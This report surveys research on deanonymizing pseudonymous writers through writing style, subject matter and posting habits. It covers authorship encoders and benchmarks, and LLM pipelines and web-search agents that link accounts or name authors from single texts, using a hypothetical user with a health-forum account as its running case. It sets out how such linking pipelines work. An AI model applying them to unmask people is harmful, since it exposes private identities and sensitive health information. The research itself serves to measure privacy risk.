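The subreddits a person comments in help identify their account even without any text. In the tests by Andrews and Bishop, an encoder that received only the subreddit of each comment ranked the right account in the top eight for 30% of queries, about the same as an encoder that received only the text (29%). An encoder that received the text, subreddit and hour of each comment did so for 65%. Text and subreddits evidently complement each other, since many people visit the same few forums or write alike, but fewer do both.

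Ines's accounts are on different sites, so the closest figure is the 59% for text and posting hour, or the 51% for text alone if either site hides posting times. Both figures come from comparing Reddit posts with other Reddit posts, though.

### Time between samples

The two samples are at most a month apart in the ranking test and can be about half a year apart in the linking test. Neither test varies the gap while keeping everything else the same, but two studies cited in Wang's survey come closer to doing so. In a German benchmark, the F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) for deciding whether two reviews share an author was 0.90 for reviews up to a year apart and 0.69 for those nine to ten years apart. For six nineteenth-century French novelists, the average probability that a classifier gave to the true author fell from 0.95 for books published within a year of each other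 to 0.81 for books fifteen years apart.

These declines are slow, so a new account opened two or three years after an old one would probably still resemble it in style, although people's interests and daily routines may change faster.

Andrews and Bishop also tested their encoder on 169,663 Twitter users, with queries from August 2016 and candidates from October. It did much worse than on Reddit, ranking the right account among the first eight for only 18% of queries, even though every user had also been in the training data. The longer gap may be part of the reason. The researchers also had access to only about 1% of tweets, so their samples consisted of scattered posts, and Twitter has no subreddits. Even with text alone, the mean reciprocal rank was 0.117, compared with 0.200 on Reddit, so accuracy on one platform is a poor guide to accuracy on another.

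### Shared and different subjects

The topics of both same-author and different-author pairs affect test results. If different authors write about different topics, an encoder can tell them apart without learning anything about style. Wang describes a Reddit experiment that measured this effect with the AUC, the probability that a same-author pair scores higher than a different-author pair (0.5 is chance). The AUC was 0.79 when the texts in different-author pairs came from anywhere in the data, and 0.58 when they came from the same conversation.

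The opposite problem arises when one author's texts are about different subjects. In another study that Wang cites, the best of twelve older methods was right only slightly more often than chance when judging Reddit texts whose subjects did not match. Anyone trying to link Ines's accounts faces this harder condition, because everyone on the health forum writes about the same illness, while her posts on the discussion site are about cycling and buses.

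But her main account covers a variety of subjects, which would help an attacker. Wang reports a study of 21 students in which a classifier trained on texts about one subject had to identify who wrote texts about another. It did better when the training texts covered several subjects, even when the amount of text stayed the same. For one type of text, accuracy rose from 19% to 26%. A varied history makes it easier to separate a person's writing habits from the vocabulary of any one subject.

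### Single documents and text length

AuthBench, which Huang and colleagues published in September 2026, covers far more kinds of writing than the Reddit tests. It contains 428,150 documents by 153,825 people, in ten languages and nine broad genres. The main test has 21,002 queries and a pool of 21,808 documents. The best model placed a document by the right author among its top five results for 25.8% of queries. For social media, about two fifths of the documents, the best result was 23.6%, and a method that counts short character sequences scored 19.8%.

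These figures are much lower than those for Reddit in 2021, but they do not mean that matching has become harder, because the tests differ. Each AuthBench query is a single document rather than 16 posts, and the models receive no posting times or forum names. AuthBench also tests ordinary text models rather than encoders trained to recognise authors, such as LUAR, which would probably do better on the same documents.

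The amount of text accounts for much of the difference. The best results in AuthBench by document length were:

- up to 10 tokens: 19%
- 11 to 100 tokens: 22%
- 101 to 500 tokens: 44%
- more than 500 tokens: 54%

A sample of 16 posts in the test by Khan and colleagues contains up to 512 tokens, which puts it near the top of this range. With text alone, their encoder found the right account among the first four for 44% of queries and among the first eight for 51%, in a pool five times as large. The comparison is rough because AuthBench's longest documents include pieces of books, but the two benchmarks' results look closer when the texts are of similar length.

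Other studies in Wang's survey had similar results. In a German test of whether two texts share an author, the F1 score rose from about 0.78 with 25 words to nearly 1 with 900. A neural network that assigned single tweets to one of 50 people was right 54% of the time after training on 50 tweets by each person and 76% after training on 1,000. A short post therefore protects its writer less if they have posted a lot elsewhere. Accuracy also falls when there are more candidates. For one encoder from 2022, it fell from 91% with 10 candidates to 72% with 250.

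AuthBench also tests yes-or-no decisions, and these results look far better than the rankings. The best model in that test has an equal error rate of 7.6%, yet it places the right author in the first five for only 24.7% of queries. At that error rate, it would still wrongly accept more than 1,600 other authors per query in a pool of this size. The yes-or-no decisions are also easier because many of the other authors in the pool write in a different language from the query's author.

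### Genre

The type of writing affects accuracy even more than length does. The table shows the share of AuthBench queries with a correct document among the first five results, for the best neural model in each genre and for a method that counts character sequences.

| Genre | Best neural model | Character counts |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 84% | 61% |
| Questions and answers | 68% | 46% |
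| Poetry | 67% | 44% |
| Literature | 54% | 32% |
| News | 31% | 17% |
| Social media | 24% | 20% |
| Blogs | 23% | 9% |
| Product reviews | 12% | 5% |
| Media reviews | 9% | 4% |

Subject matter probably explains some of this gap. A researcher tends to write several papers on the same topic, while a customer may review a kettle and then a pair of shoes. AuthBench also cuts long documents into pieces, so for some queries the correct answer may be another piece of the same book or paper. Huang and colleagues warn that genre, language and length overlap in their data, and that differences between groups may partly come from the sources.

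The most extreme figures also come from few queries. The published scores for media reviews differ by multiples of about 1.75 percentage points, which implies about 57 queries, so the best model's 9% would be five successes. The result for product reviews comes from a larger group and is almost as low, so the broad pattern holds.

On social media, the best neural model beats character counts by only four points, the smallest lead among the larger genres. General text models evidently get little more from a single post than simple counting does. Matching social media accounts requires many posts from each account, an encoder trained on authorship, or both.

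AuthBench identifies each author by source and username together, so a query and its match always come from the same source, whereas Ines's case requires a comparison across sources. Changing genre can reduce accuracy more than changing subject. Wang describes a study of 21 students in which a classifier identified the author 94% of the time when the text was on a new subject, but only 82% when it was in a new genre.

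Another experiment in the survey tested classifiers when the topic was a misleading cue. The researchers trained a classifier on fan fiction in which each author wrote about one fictional world, then tested it on the same authors' writing about different worlds. Accuracy dropped from 100% to 45% for a method based on three-character sequences. Ines's posts on the health forum could mislead a classifier in a similar way, since on the surface they look most like posts by other people with the same diagnosis.

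The 2025 tests by Agarwal and colleagues were designed for this problem. In one case, the query is a text explaining how to make a curtain tie-back, and the correct match is a news report by the same person about earthquakes in Turkey and Syria. The pool also contains instructions for making a rug and a news text about media coverage of the conflict between Russia and Ukraine, both by other people. A standard word-matching formula used by search engines never ranked the correct document in the top eight in either collection. LUAR did so for 7% of queries in the collection of long documents and 18% in the collection of medium-length ones. It did poorly partly because it reads only 32 tokens from each document and relies on having up to 16 documents per author.

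The largest language model did far better, scoring the 42% and 60% reported in the previous section. For both collections, the right document was among the model's first 100 candidates for about 85% of queries. An investigator with time to read 100 documents would usually have the right one among them, along with about 99 wrong ones.

These results show that changing genre and subject is not enough to hide an author from a large enough model. They apply to documents of at least 80 words by people who had no reason to disguise their writing. Many social media posts are shorter, and results for a set of short posts may differ from those for a single longer text.

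### Language

The best AuthBench result for Chinese was 42.5%, compared with 27.0% for English, 19.6% for Korean and 19.0% for Russian. The mix of genres differs between languages, so these results do not establish that Chinese writers are easier to identify, but they do show that English figures cannot be assumed to hold for other languages. No single model was best in every language, and for Arabic, counts of character sequences narrowly beat every neural model.

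Linking a person's real-name account in one language to their pseudonymous account in another requires comparing texts across languages. In a study that Wang cites, a classifier trained on Greek texts was right 35% of the time on other Greek texts, but only 1% of the time on English machine translations. In another study, of six nineteenth-century authors, a classifier that worked on English translations of their Spanish texts reached 88% accuracy, compared with 95% for a similar method within English. With only six candidates, though, even weak evidence of authorship may be enough. The multilingual encoders described earlier can handle many languages, but their tests compare texts within one language at a time.

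### What split accounts leave out

In both tests by Khan and colleagues, the two samples in every true pair come from the same account. Such samples are probably more alike than samples from a person's main and secret accounts, so the benchmark figures are probably too high for cases like Ines's.

The two halves of each account are particularly similar in the ranking test. Andrews and Bishop included only accounts with at least 100 comments in September 2016, a pace at which someone writes 16 consecutive comments in about five days. The test therefore compares a few days in early September with a few days later in the month, when many people are still following the same news, playing the same game or arguing in the same forum. By contrast, if Ines posts on the health forum twice a month, 16 of her posts cover eight months.

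Splitting a user's history by date or community, as Lermen and colleagues did, makes the halves less alike. But they describe their split between film communities as imitating someone who discusses similar topics on two platforms. Splitting a history cannot reproduce a person's decision to keep two parts of their life apart.

The Wikipedia cases come closer, because they involve separate accounts whose owners often tried to hide the connection. Andrews and Bishop trained a small classifier on top of their text-only encoder with 72 pairs of accounts, then tested it on 54 others, half of which matched according to Wikipedia's editors. It was right for 72% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, the true accuracy could plausibly be between 60% and 84%. Both accounts in each pair wrote on the same site, and judging a pair is much easier than finding one account among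 thousands. The result suggests that some signal survives an attempt at concealment, but it doesn't show how well a search would work.

The benchmarks also leave out evidence a determined searcher could use. The encoders in the Reddit ranking test use only 16 posts and at most 32 tokens of each, while Ines's main account has years of posts that anyone can read in full. The encoders are also not used to check whether two accounts describe the same school, illness or home town. The split-account figures may therefore be too high for an encoder comparing two dissimilar accounts, and too low for a person who combines an encoder with all the other public information.

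## Diagnostic tests: writing style, subject matter or posting habits

Benchmarks measure how often an encoder matches accounts correctly, but don't show which clues it uses. An encoder that matched Ines's two accounts might have relied on how she punctuates, what she writes about or when she posts.

These clues fail in different ways. An encoder that relies on subject matter would probably miss Ines, who never mentions cycling on the health forum. It might instead match a forum member who does mention cycling to a stranger who also cycles. An encoder that relies on style could still find Ines when she changes subject, and when it erred, it would pick people who write like her. Her posting hours also stay the same across subjects, but so many people share them that they can only support other evidence for a match.

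To find out which clues matter, researchers change one and hold the others as steady as they can. They can remove the words that reveal the subject, or rewrite a text in a different style while keeping its meaning. They can also leave the text unchanged and compare posts by different authors on the same subject, or by one author on different subjects.

### Hiding the content words

*Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* applied the first two designs to LUAR. The researchers first hid content words (nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs) in the training data. If Ines wrote "My old bike rattled badly on the cobbles", the encoder would see "My ___ ___ ___ ___ on the ___". A lighter version hid only the nouns. They then tested the encoders on unmasked text. An encoder that could learn only from content words should have done very badly.

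Most of the changes in accuracy were small. One variant chose which words to hide by how distinctive they were of a document, and its heavy masking hid about 44% of the words. The mean reciprocal rank fell slightly on Reddit (from 0.360 to 0.345) and Amazon reviews (from 0.636 to 0.615), but it fell by 29% on fan fiction (from 0.434 to 0.306) and by 22% on the Chinese social network Weibo (from 0.559 to 0.434). The conclusion that content words matter little therefore holds better for some kinds of text than for others.

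When the researchers hid only proper names in training, the fan fiction encoder did better on all three kinds of English text. About 35% of the nouns in the fan fiction are proper names, compared with 22% on Reddit. An encoder can learn to tell fan fiction authors apart by their characters' names, which doesn't help with other kinds of text.

Masking shows that an encoder can learn to match authors without most content words, but an ordinary encoder, which saw those words in training, may still rely on them. An experiment with Amazon reviews in Wang's survey suggests that the content words alone, or the other words alone, work nearly as well as the full text, so someone who hid only one kind of clue would still leave the other. The F1 score for deciding whether two reviews share an author was 0.831 with the full text, 0.786 with the content words hidden and 0.795 with the content words alone.

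### Changing the style and keeping the meaning

The second experiment on LUAR did the reverse. The researchers used a language model to paraphrase the queries but left the candidate pool unchanged. Because some paraphrases lost the original meaning, they kept only the eight best paraphrases from the 16 comments in each query, and used the same eight comments in the unparaphrased version. For comparison, they ran the same test with SBERT, a general-purpose encoder built to represent meaning. The table gives the mean reciprocal ranks.

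| Kind of text | LUAR, original | LUAR, paraphrased | SBERT, original | SBERT, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.263 | 0.026 | 0.043 | 0.026 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.266 | 0.025 | 0.165 | 0.069 |
| Fan fiction | 0.325 | 0.139 | 0.203 | 0.167 |

Paraphrasing the Reddit text cut LUAR's score by 90%, leaving it level with SBERT, which encodes meaning. LUAR's whole advantage over SBERT on Reddit therefore came from features that paraphrasing destroys. On the other two kinds of text, LUAR fell below SBERT.

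Bad paraphrases could have caused the same drop by altering the subject matter. However, the researchers found almost no correlation between how well a paraphrase kept its meaning and how far the right author fell in the ranking. This check could still miss paraphrases that keep the general meaning but replace a telling word. Changing Ines's "derailleur" to "gear part", for example, would remove a clue about her hobby along with her style.

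The researchers also compared versions of LUAR trained on about 100,000, one million and five million Reddit authors. Paraphrasing lowered their scores by 0.169, 0.237 and 0.261 respectively, and the paper suggests that the versions trained on more authors match better partly because they are more sensitive to style. But those versions also had higher scores to begin with, and each of the three lost about 90% of its score. The results are equally consistent with an encoder that gets better at using every clue as its training data grow.

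Finally, the researchers tested LUAR on sorting tasks it was never trained for. It was better than SBERT at telling apart broad styles, such as Shakespeare, song lyrics and tweets, but worse at telling apart financial news stories by topic. Both results fit an encoder of style, although the styles in the first collection also differ in subject.

The paper concludes that LUAR's success is largely due to style, and that it may be impossible to separate style completely from content. Wang cites it for the view that such encoders capture style "only loosely", which is hard to reconcile with these results. An earlier study of other encoders, in the same survey, did conclude that they relied mostly on meaning.

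### Different authors on the same subject

In *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022) controlled for subject matter by choosing which authors to compare. They trained encoders on triplets of Reddit comments, each made up of an anchor, another comment by the same author, and a comment by a different author (the negative). They drew the negative from the same conversation as the anchor, from the same subreddit, or from anywhere in the data. People in one conversation are usually discussing the same thing, so an encoder trained on same-conversation negatives has to rely on some other difference to tell authors apart.

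The encoder trained without same-conversation pairs had an AUC of 0.79, but this fell to 0.58 when the different-author pairs in the test came from the same conversation, where subject matter doesn't help tell authors apart. For the encoder trained on same-conversation pairs, the AUC fell only from 0.71 to 0.69, so it probably relied much less on subject matter.

Content can still help tell authors apart within a conversation. Wegmann and colleagues point out that if one message mentions "my husband" and another "my wife", they almost certainly come from different people, whatever their style.

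To see what their best encoder had learned, they sorted nearly 15,000 comments into seven clusters by embedding. In one cluster, 97% of the comments had no final punctuation, compared with an average of 37% in the others. Another contained most of the comments with "didnt" for "didn't". In a third, 90% used curly apostrophes, which were almost absent elsewhere. About 46% of pairs of comments by the same author fell in the same cluster, compared with 20% by chance.

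A curly apostrophe often depends on the keyboard or app rather than on the writer, so part of what looks like style may reflect the writer's usual device. It can link two accounts on unrelated subjects, but that clue disappears if Ines uses her phone for one and her laptop for the other. Wang cites a study of tweets in which the distance between one person's mobile and desktop writing was about 1.4 times the distance between samples of their mobile writing.

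The same researchers devised a stricter test, in which the encoder must match a sentence either to one with the same style and a different meaning or to a paraphrase in a different style. An encoder that captured only style would always choose the first. Their best encoder did so in 42% of cases, compared with 24% for one trained without controlling for subject matter. Random guessing would give 50%, so even the best encoder favoured content over style.

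In a similar test in *StyleDistance* (Patel, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), LUAR matched sentences by style in only 3% of cases. This result and the paraphrase experiment seem to conflict because the two tests measure different things. In the forced choice, the wrong answer repeats most of the sentence's meaning and many of its words, which two accounts on different sites would rarely do. The test also uses single sentences, whereas LUAR is designed for up to 16 posts, and a single sentence may contain no contraction, number or misspelling that helps identify its author. When content did not favour either answer, LUAR matched sentences by style 86% of the time. LUAR evidently encodes both style and content, and its matches depend on which is the stronger clue in the texts being compared.

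### The same author on different subjects

The most relevant design for Ines follows the same author across different subjects. Wang describes a small Greek study in which two journalists each wrote about culture and politics. A classifier identified the author in 96% of cases and the subject in 79.5%. When the researchers kept only 22 measures that seemed unrelated to subject, it identified the subject 49% of the time, no better than guessing, but still identified the author 93% of the time. With only two authors, the study provides little evidence about searches of large pools, but it shows that a classifier can recognize an author from measures that don't reveal the subject.

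Some habits identify users across subjects more reliably than others. In a study of 4,697 Reddit users who use emoji, also covered in Wang's survey, accuracy based on emoji habits barely changed when the test moved to other subreddits, while accuracy based on a set of traditional features fell by about 27 percentage points.

A change of subject often brings a change of register, the kind of language that suits a situation. The survey includes nine authors who wrote in both classical and vernacular Chinese. Classifiers trained on their classical texts identified them well in other classical texts, but performed close to chance on their vernacular ones. The linguist Jack Grieve has argued that authorship methods mainly detect such differences in register between individuals, rather than a fixed personal style. If he is right, Ines gets some protection by writing more seriously on the health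 forum than about buses. But English-speaking forum users rarely change their language as much as the nine Chinese authors did.

Cross-topic tests are also hard to build. On one benchmark with different topics in training and testing, a model given only content words reached an AUC of 0.95. An encoder may therefore score well on a "cross-topic" benchmark without relying on style.

### What style-only encoders give up

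StyleDistance goes further in controlling for subject by using artificial sentences. Patel and colleagues chose 40 features of style, such as contractions, long words and the active voice. For each feature, GPT-4 wrote 100 pairs of near-paraphrases, in which one sentence had the feature and the other had less of it or none. Human judges agreed with the labels 92% of the time. Patel and colleagues then trained the encoder on triplets made from these sentences, in which half the negatives were paraphrases of the anchor. For the final version, half the training data came from this set and half from the Reddit triplets of Wegmann and colleagues.

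A list of 40 features cannot include every writing habit that could identify a person. To test the encoder on unlisted habits, the researchers used a version trained only on artificial sentences and removed the tested features, and similar ones, from its training data. It chose style over content in 18% of cases, down from 31%. Some of its ability to recognize style therefore carries over to habits it was not trained on.

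Qiu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) extended the method to nine languages in *mStyleDistance* and reported that, on their own multilingual tests of style, it outperformed existing encoders.

The most recent comparison is the STEB benchmark by Rivera Soto and colleagues, from June 2026. In the table, CISR is the encoder from Wegmann and colleagues, and the LUAR figures are from the version that did best at finding authors. Subject matter provides clues in the "easy" pairs but not in the "hard" ones. The last column gives the accuracy at matching texts by style when a decoy shares their subject.

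| Encoder | Finding other texts by an author (mean reciprocal rank) | Easy pairs (AUC) | Hard pairs (AUC) | Style despite a decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 11% |
| STAR | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 14% |
| StyleDistance | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 44% |
| CISR | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 32% |
| mStyleDistance | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 38% |

StyleDistance and CISR score only one to four points higher than LUAR on the hard pairs, and much lower at finding authors. STAR is named as a style encoder, but its training did not control for subject, and it behaves much like LUAR. StyleDistance's lead in the last column is partly due to its training data, which included two of the eleven datasets behind that figure. Without those two, it leads CISR by only about two points.

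mStyleDistance did worst at matching authors, and not only in English. On texts in French, Italian, Polish and Spanish its mean reciprocal rank was 0.15, compared with 0.44 for StyleDistance, which trained on English alone. An encoder can thus recognise many features of style and still be poor at telling people apart.

Wang describes a newer encoder, from 2026, that loses much less performance and trains without author labels. A language model first paraphrases a text, and a network then has to rebuild the original from the paraphrase's meaning and a vector from the style encoder. The vector is useful only if it holds what the paraphrase lost. This encoder had an AUC of 0.74 at deciding whether two texts share an author, compared with 0.78 for LUAR, and it was almost as good as StyleDistance at recognising features of style. If that result holds for large pools, ignoring subject matter may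 reduce an encoder's performance less than the STEB figures suggest.

### Confound or signal

Most authorship researchers treat subject matter as a confound, a factor that produces correct answers for the wrong reason. If a user reviews only action films, a model can learn to recognise them from words about car chases and explosions, and it will do well on any test made of their reviews. But it may have learned nothing that would identify the user in a post about gardening, and the test would not reveal this. The problem is worse for a court or a moderator, because the same words also match other fans of action films.

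Networks readily learn this shortcut of relying on content instead of style. Wang also reports an experiment with parallel Bible translations in which researchers controlled how closely content and style were correlated. A classifier trained on data where content always predicted the answer was 94.9% accurate when tested under the same conditions, but only 55.3% accurate when content no longer helped. A classifier trained on data where content never helped was about 87% accurate in both tests.

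Someone trying to unmask Ines has no reason to separate style from subject matter. Even *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* calls content a "perfectly legitimate" way to tell authors apart in some cases, such as a forum member who writes on only a few subjects. Andrews and Bishop, and later Khan and colleagues, gave their encoders the hour and forum of each post because these improved the matches. An attacker can also use the phrase "my husband", which confounds a test of style, to rule out many candidates.

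A result that is weak evidence that an encoder captures writing style can still be strong evidence of a privacy risk. Suppose an encoder correctly links 40 of 100 pairs of accounts, and 30 of those links depend on a shared hobby. A careful researcher testing for style would discount those 30 links, but the owners of the linked accounts have still lost their pseudonymity.

In a collection of news articles where each journalist covers a fixed beat, heavy rewriting by a language model did not change how accurately the journalists could be identified, according to a study in Wang's survey. On blogs, the same kind of rewriting reduced LUAR's accuracy by 66.5 percentage points. The news result provides almost no information about style, but it means that journalists who always cover the same beat can be recognised even after a machine has rewritten every sentence.

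The type of clue an encoder uses also affects how easily someone can catch a mistake. If an encoder wrongly matches two cyclists because both write about cycling, a person checking the match may be reassured by the shared hobby, even though it isn't independent evidence. A useful check needs a clue that the encoder did not use, and for most encoders nobody can say with confidence which clues those are.

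## Experiments that add large language models

An encoder measures the distance between two accounts but doesn't explain it. A large language model can read both accounts and point out that each mentions a teaching job in the same city, or that one writer has children and the other has none. In February 2026, Lermen and colleagues tested how well models can link accounts using facts like these. Their method relies mainly on what people reveal about themselves, which is subject matter that authorship researchers usually try to exclude.

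### Summaries, a shortlist and a comparison

The method first uses a language model to summarise each account. The summary of Ines's forum account might mention teaching, bipolar disorder and bad sleep during exam season, and that of her main account teaching, cycling, detective novels and a particular city's buses.

A second model turns each summary into an embedding, and a nearest-neighbour search finds the accounts with the most similar summaries. Unlike LUAR's embeddings, these represent the meaning of a text. They are also made from the summary rather than the posts, so Ines's spelling and punctuation have little or no effect on them.

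Many teachers have similar summaries, so the right account is often near the top of the list but not first. A language model therefore compares the shortlisted accounts with the query and chooses the best match. The method then gives this match a confidence score and reports the match only if the score is above a threshold.

The researchers tested this on three datasets. In the results below, every query has a true match in the pool. The next section covers queries with no true match.

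### Finding LinkedIn users on Hacker News

The first dataset contains 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from their accounts on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. After removing direct identifiers, the researchers searched about 89,000 active Hacker News accounts for the one belonging to each profile's owner.

One model chose the best of the top 100 candidates or abstained. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then checked the chosen pair and gave a confidence score. The table shows recall at three levels of precision.

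| Method | 90% precision | 98% precision | 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embedding search alone | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| Search and low-effort reasoning | 55.0% | 44.8% | 36.0% |
| Search and high-effort reasoning | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

"Effort" here means how much text the model generates to work through a problem before it answers. Reasoning doubles recall at 90% precision and multiplies it by ten at 99%, but the comparison at 99% depends on very few errors. Search alone found about 43 people at that level, and one wrong match among them would have pushed precision below 99%. With high-effort reasoning, the method found about 445 people and could have made four wrong matches while staying above 99%. The exact recall with reasoning is uncertain, because the researchers reported 33.0% instead of 45.1% for the full pool when they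 varied the pool's size. Search alone stayed at about 4%, so reasoning still clearly improves recall.

### Film fans with something in common

The second dataset shows how much two accounts must overlap to be matched. It contains 9,781 Reddit users who wrote in the site's largest film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones during 2024. The researchers treated each person's posts in the large forum as one account and those in the smaller forums as another. A language model reduced each account to a list of film reviews, each with a title, a date and a rating. The model usually inferred the rating from the tone.

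| Films discussed in both halves | Users | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2–4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5–9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |
| All users | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% |

Recall rises steeply with the number of shared films, but only one user in 40 had ten or more. These users probably also wrote the most, so longer reviews may explain some of the rise. The researchers excluded anyone whose two halves shared no film, so recall for film fans in general would be below 8.5%.

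The result suggests that a pseudonymous user loses protection gradually, with each opinion or fact that also appears under another name. If Ines reviewed one detective novel on both sites, it would rarely give her away, but reviewing ten of the same novels on both would put her at much greater risk.

### Histories a year apart

The third dataset uses all kinds of comments. The researchers took Reddit users with at least 200 comments over three years or more and split each history into two halves of at least 100 comments each, leaving out a year in the middle. They searched 10,000 later halves for the matches to 5,000 earlier ones. The summaries were lists of lasting traits such as a city, a profession, a hobby or a medical condition.

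Embedding search ranked the right account first for about 60% of queries and in the top 15 for about 80%. A language model then chose one of those 15 accounts, so recall could not exceed about 80%.

Similarity turned out to be a poor guide to whether a match was correct. Two summaries full of common traits can be very similar even if they describe different people. The researchers therefore ranked all the proposed matches in a tournament. In each of 15 rounds, a small language model saw two proposed matches at a time and judged which was more plausible. Each match had a rating r, which the researchers updated with a standard formula for the probability that match A beats match B:

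P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)]

For example, if A has a rating of 2 and B a rating of 1, A should win about 73% of the time. Matches that beat strong opponents rank highest, and the method reports those first.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Embedding search alone | 38.3% | 16.0% |
| Search and selection by a model | 47.8% | 20.3% |
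| Search, selection and tournament | 67.3% | 38.4% |

The tournament adds almost 20 points at 90% precision, but it needs a large set of queries to compare with one another, so it would suit an organisation trying to link thousands of accounts at once. For someone looking only for Ines, 47.8% is the more relevant figure. The tournament also worsened results on the film data, where a stronger model had already scored the matches.

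The Netflix method is a weak baseline here because it uses only the list of subreddits where each person commented. In their abstract, Lermen and colleagues compare their results with "near 0% for the best non-LLM method", but they did not test an authorship encoder. Encoders like the one from Khan and colleagues can find many matches from text alone, even in larger pools. The experiments show that language models do far better than matching on structured facts, but they don't measure how much language models add to a good encoder.

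### Where the 68% comes from

The most widely quoted result, recall of "up to 68%" at 90% precision, appears in the abstract without being linked to a particular experiment. It is close to the results for the Reddit histories (67.3%) and for the LinkedIn test when the researchers cut the pool to 1,000 accounts (68.3%).

The abstract's figure more likely comes from the Reddit histories, even though 67.3% would normally round to 67%. The Reddit result is the highest for a full pool. If the abstract had counted reduced pools, its maximum should have been 90%, the recall in the LinkedIn test with only ten candidates. The different abstract that Lermen and colleagues used for the ICLR machine-learning conference leaves the figure out.

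The 68% figure therefore probably applies to two halves of one Reddit account, each with at least 100 comments, in a search that processes thousands of people together. The comparable figure for separate accounts on different sites is about 55%.

### Agents that search the web

Account matching requires a prepared pool of candidate accounts. Lermen and colleagues also tested agents, which are language models that can use tools, in this case web search. They gave an agent a description of a person based on that person's posts and asked it to identify them.

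The largest of these tests used 338 Hacker News users whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed names, usernames and personal websites from the descriptions but kept employers, universities, interests and the names of colleagues. The agent identified 226 people correctly (67%), named the wrong person for 25 and gave no name for the rest. Its precision was 90%, and each search cost between one and four dollars.

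Two small Reddit tests gave lower figures. In the first, the agent identified 13 of 25 academics, with 72% precision. In the second, it identified 9 of 36, with 90% precision, among people who had posted their LinkedIn pages for advice on their CVs. This second group wrote mostly about software jobs in general terms, without naming employers or projects.

All these people had made their identities public, and Lermen and colleagues warn that the edited Hacker News profiles are "much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts". Even with the names removed, the profiles still contain details that a more cautious person would never have posted.

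One test did involve people who had been promised some anonymity. In December 2025, Anthropic published transcripts of interviews in which an AI system asked 125 scientists how they used AI in their work. The company had removed some identifying details. Another researcher, Tianshi Li, had already used an agent to match projects described in the transcripts to published papers, and identified 6 scientists from 24 interviews.

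Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on transcripts of 33 scientists talking about their past research. It proposed names for 11. The researchers judged nine of these correct and rejected two because the transcripts contradicted what was known about the named scientists. They stress in a blog post that they checked the names by hand and had no independent record of who the participants were, so nine out of 33 is an estimate. It applies to people who described specific research. Scientists publish papers about their projects under their own names, which gives an agent something to match, but most people's jobs leave no such record.

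### Comparing texts in a tournament

Summaries discard most of the evidence in a person's style. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, have a language model compare the texts themselves. Because a model cannot read tens of thousands of texts at once, they divide the candidates into random groups of a fixed size, ask the model which text in each group is most likely by the query's author, and then regroup the selected texts.

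Suppose the model compares 1,000 candidates in groups of ten. The first round has 100 groups, the second has ten and the third has one, so the model makes 111 choices to find a winner. Searching 100,000 texts this way would take 11,111 choices, which is slow and expensive. Zhang and Zhang therefore use embeddings first to reduce the pool.

A single loss eliminates the right text from such a contest. If it has a 90% chance of winning each round, it survives three rounds only 73% of the time. Zhang and Zhang run the whole contest several times and combine the results by voting, so a text that lost once to a misleading text in its group has another chance in a different group.

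Zhang and Zhang report accuracy "well above chance" on anonymised peer reviews, with pools of tens of thousands of texts. That is a weak claim, since a random guess among 20,000 texts is right 0.005% of the time. They also report better accuracy than earlier methods on two standard collections, one of emails from the energy company Enron and one of blog posts.

*Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) combines the two kinds of evidence differently. Its agent calculates features of style, such as a readability score based on sentence and word length, and gives the numbers to a language model along with the texts. It does this because models tend to describe style vaguely and sometimes invent details, whereas a program can measure it exactly.

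### Naming a writer from a single text

In April 2026 several writers found that a model could identify them without a candidate pool or a web search. Piper's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* describes giving Claude Opus 4.7 an unpublished 125-word passage about a television series. The model named her as the most likely author, while ChatGPT and Gemini guessed other well-known writers. To rule out that the model had read her account details, she had a friend repeat the test on his computer and ran it again through Anthropic's API. Both tests gave the same result.

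Other writers soon repeated the experiment. According to FlowingData's *writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026), Claude identified the columnist Megan McArdle from 1,132 words of an unpublished novel. In *Automated Deanonymization is Here* (2026), the blogger jefftk tried three short unpublished texts, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all identified the right author each time. But none linked the blogger to four college application essays the blogger wrote in 2003. The blogger attributes this to a change of style over the years, though the models' training data may also have included little of the blogger's early writing.

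These tests are good illustrations but weak evidence, because most of the people who ran them are prolific writers, and people are more likely to report a success than a failure. Some others found that the model failed, or that it succeeded only when the topic of the text revealed who they were.

A systematic test followed in November, in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave models 18,677 texts, one at a time, and asked for the author's name or username and a level of confidence. The models had no search tools, candidate lists or samples of anyone's writing. Nearly all the tests used programming interfaces instead of chat apps, because in an early trial a coding tool had quoted its user's email address.

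To prevent the models from identifying authors from memorized text, the researchers used writing that was either private or very recent. The largest set contains 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public, and only the co-author who had helped run the conference had access to them. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews, Claude Opus 5.5 for 49%, Google's Gemini 4 Argon for 38%, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for 22% and the open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 5%.

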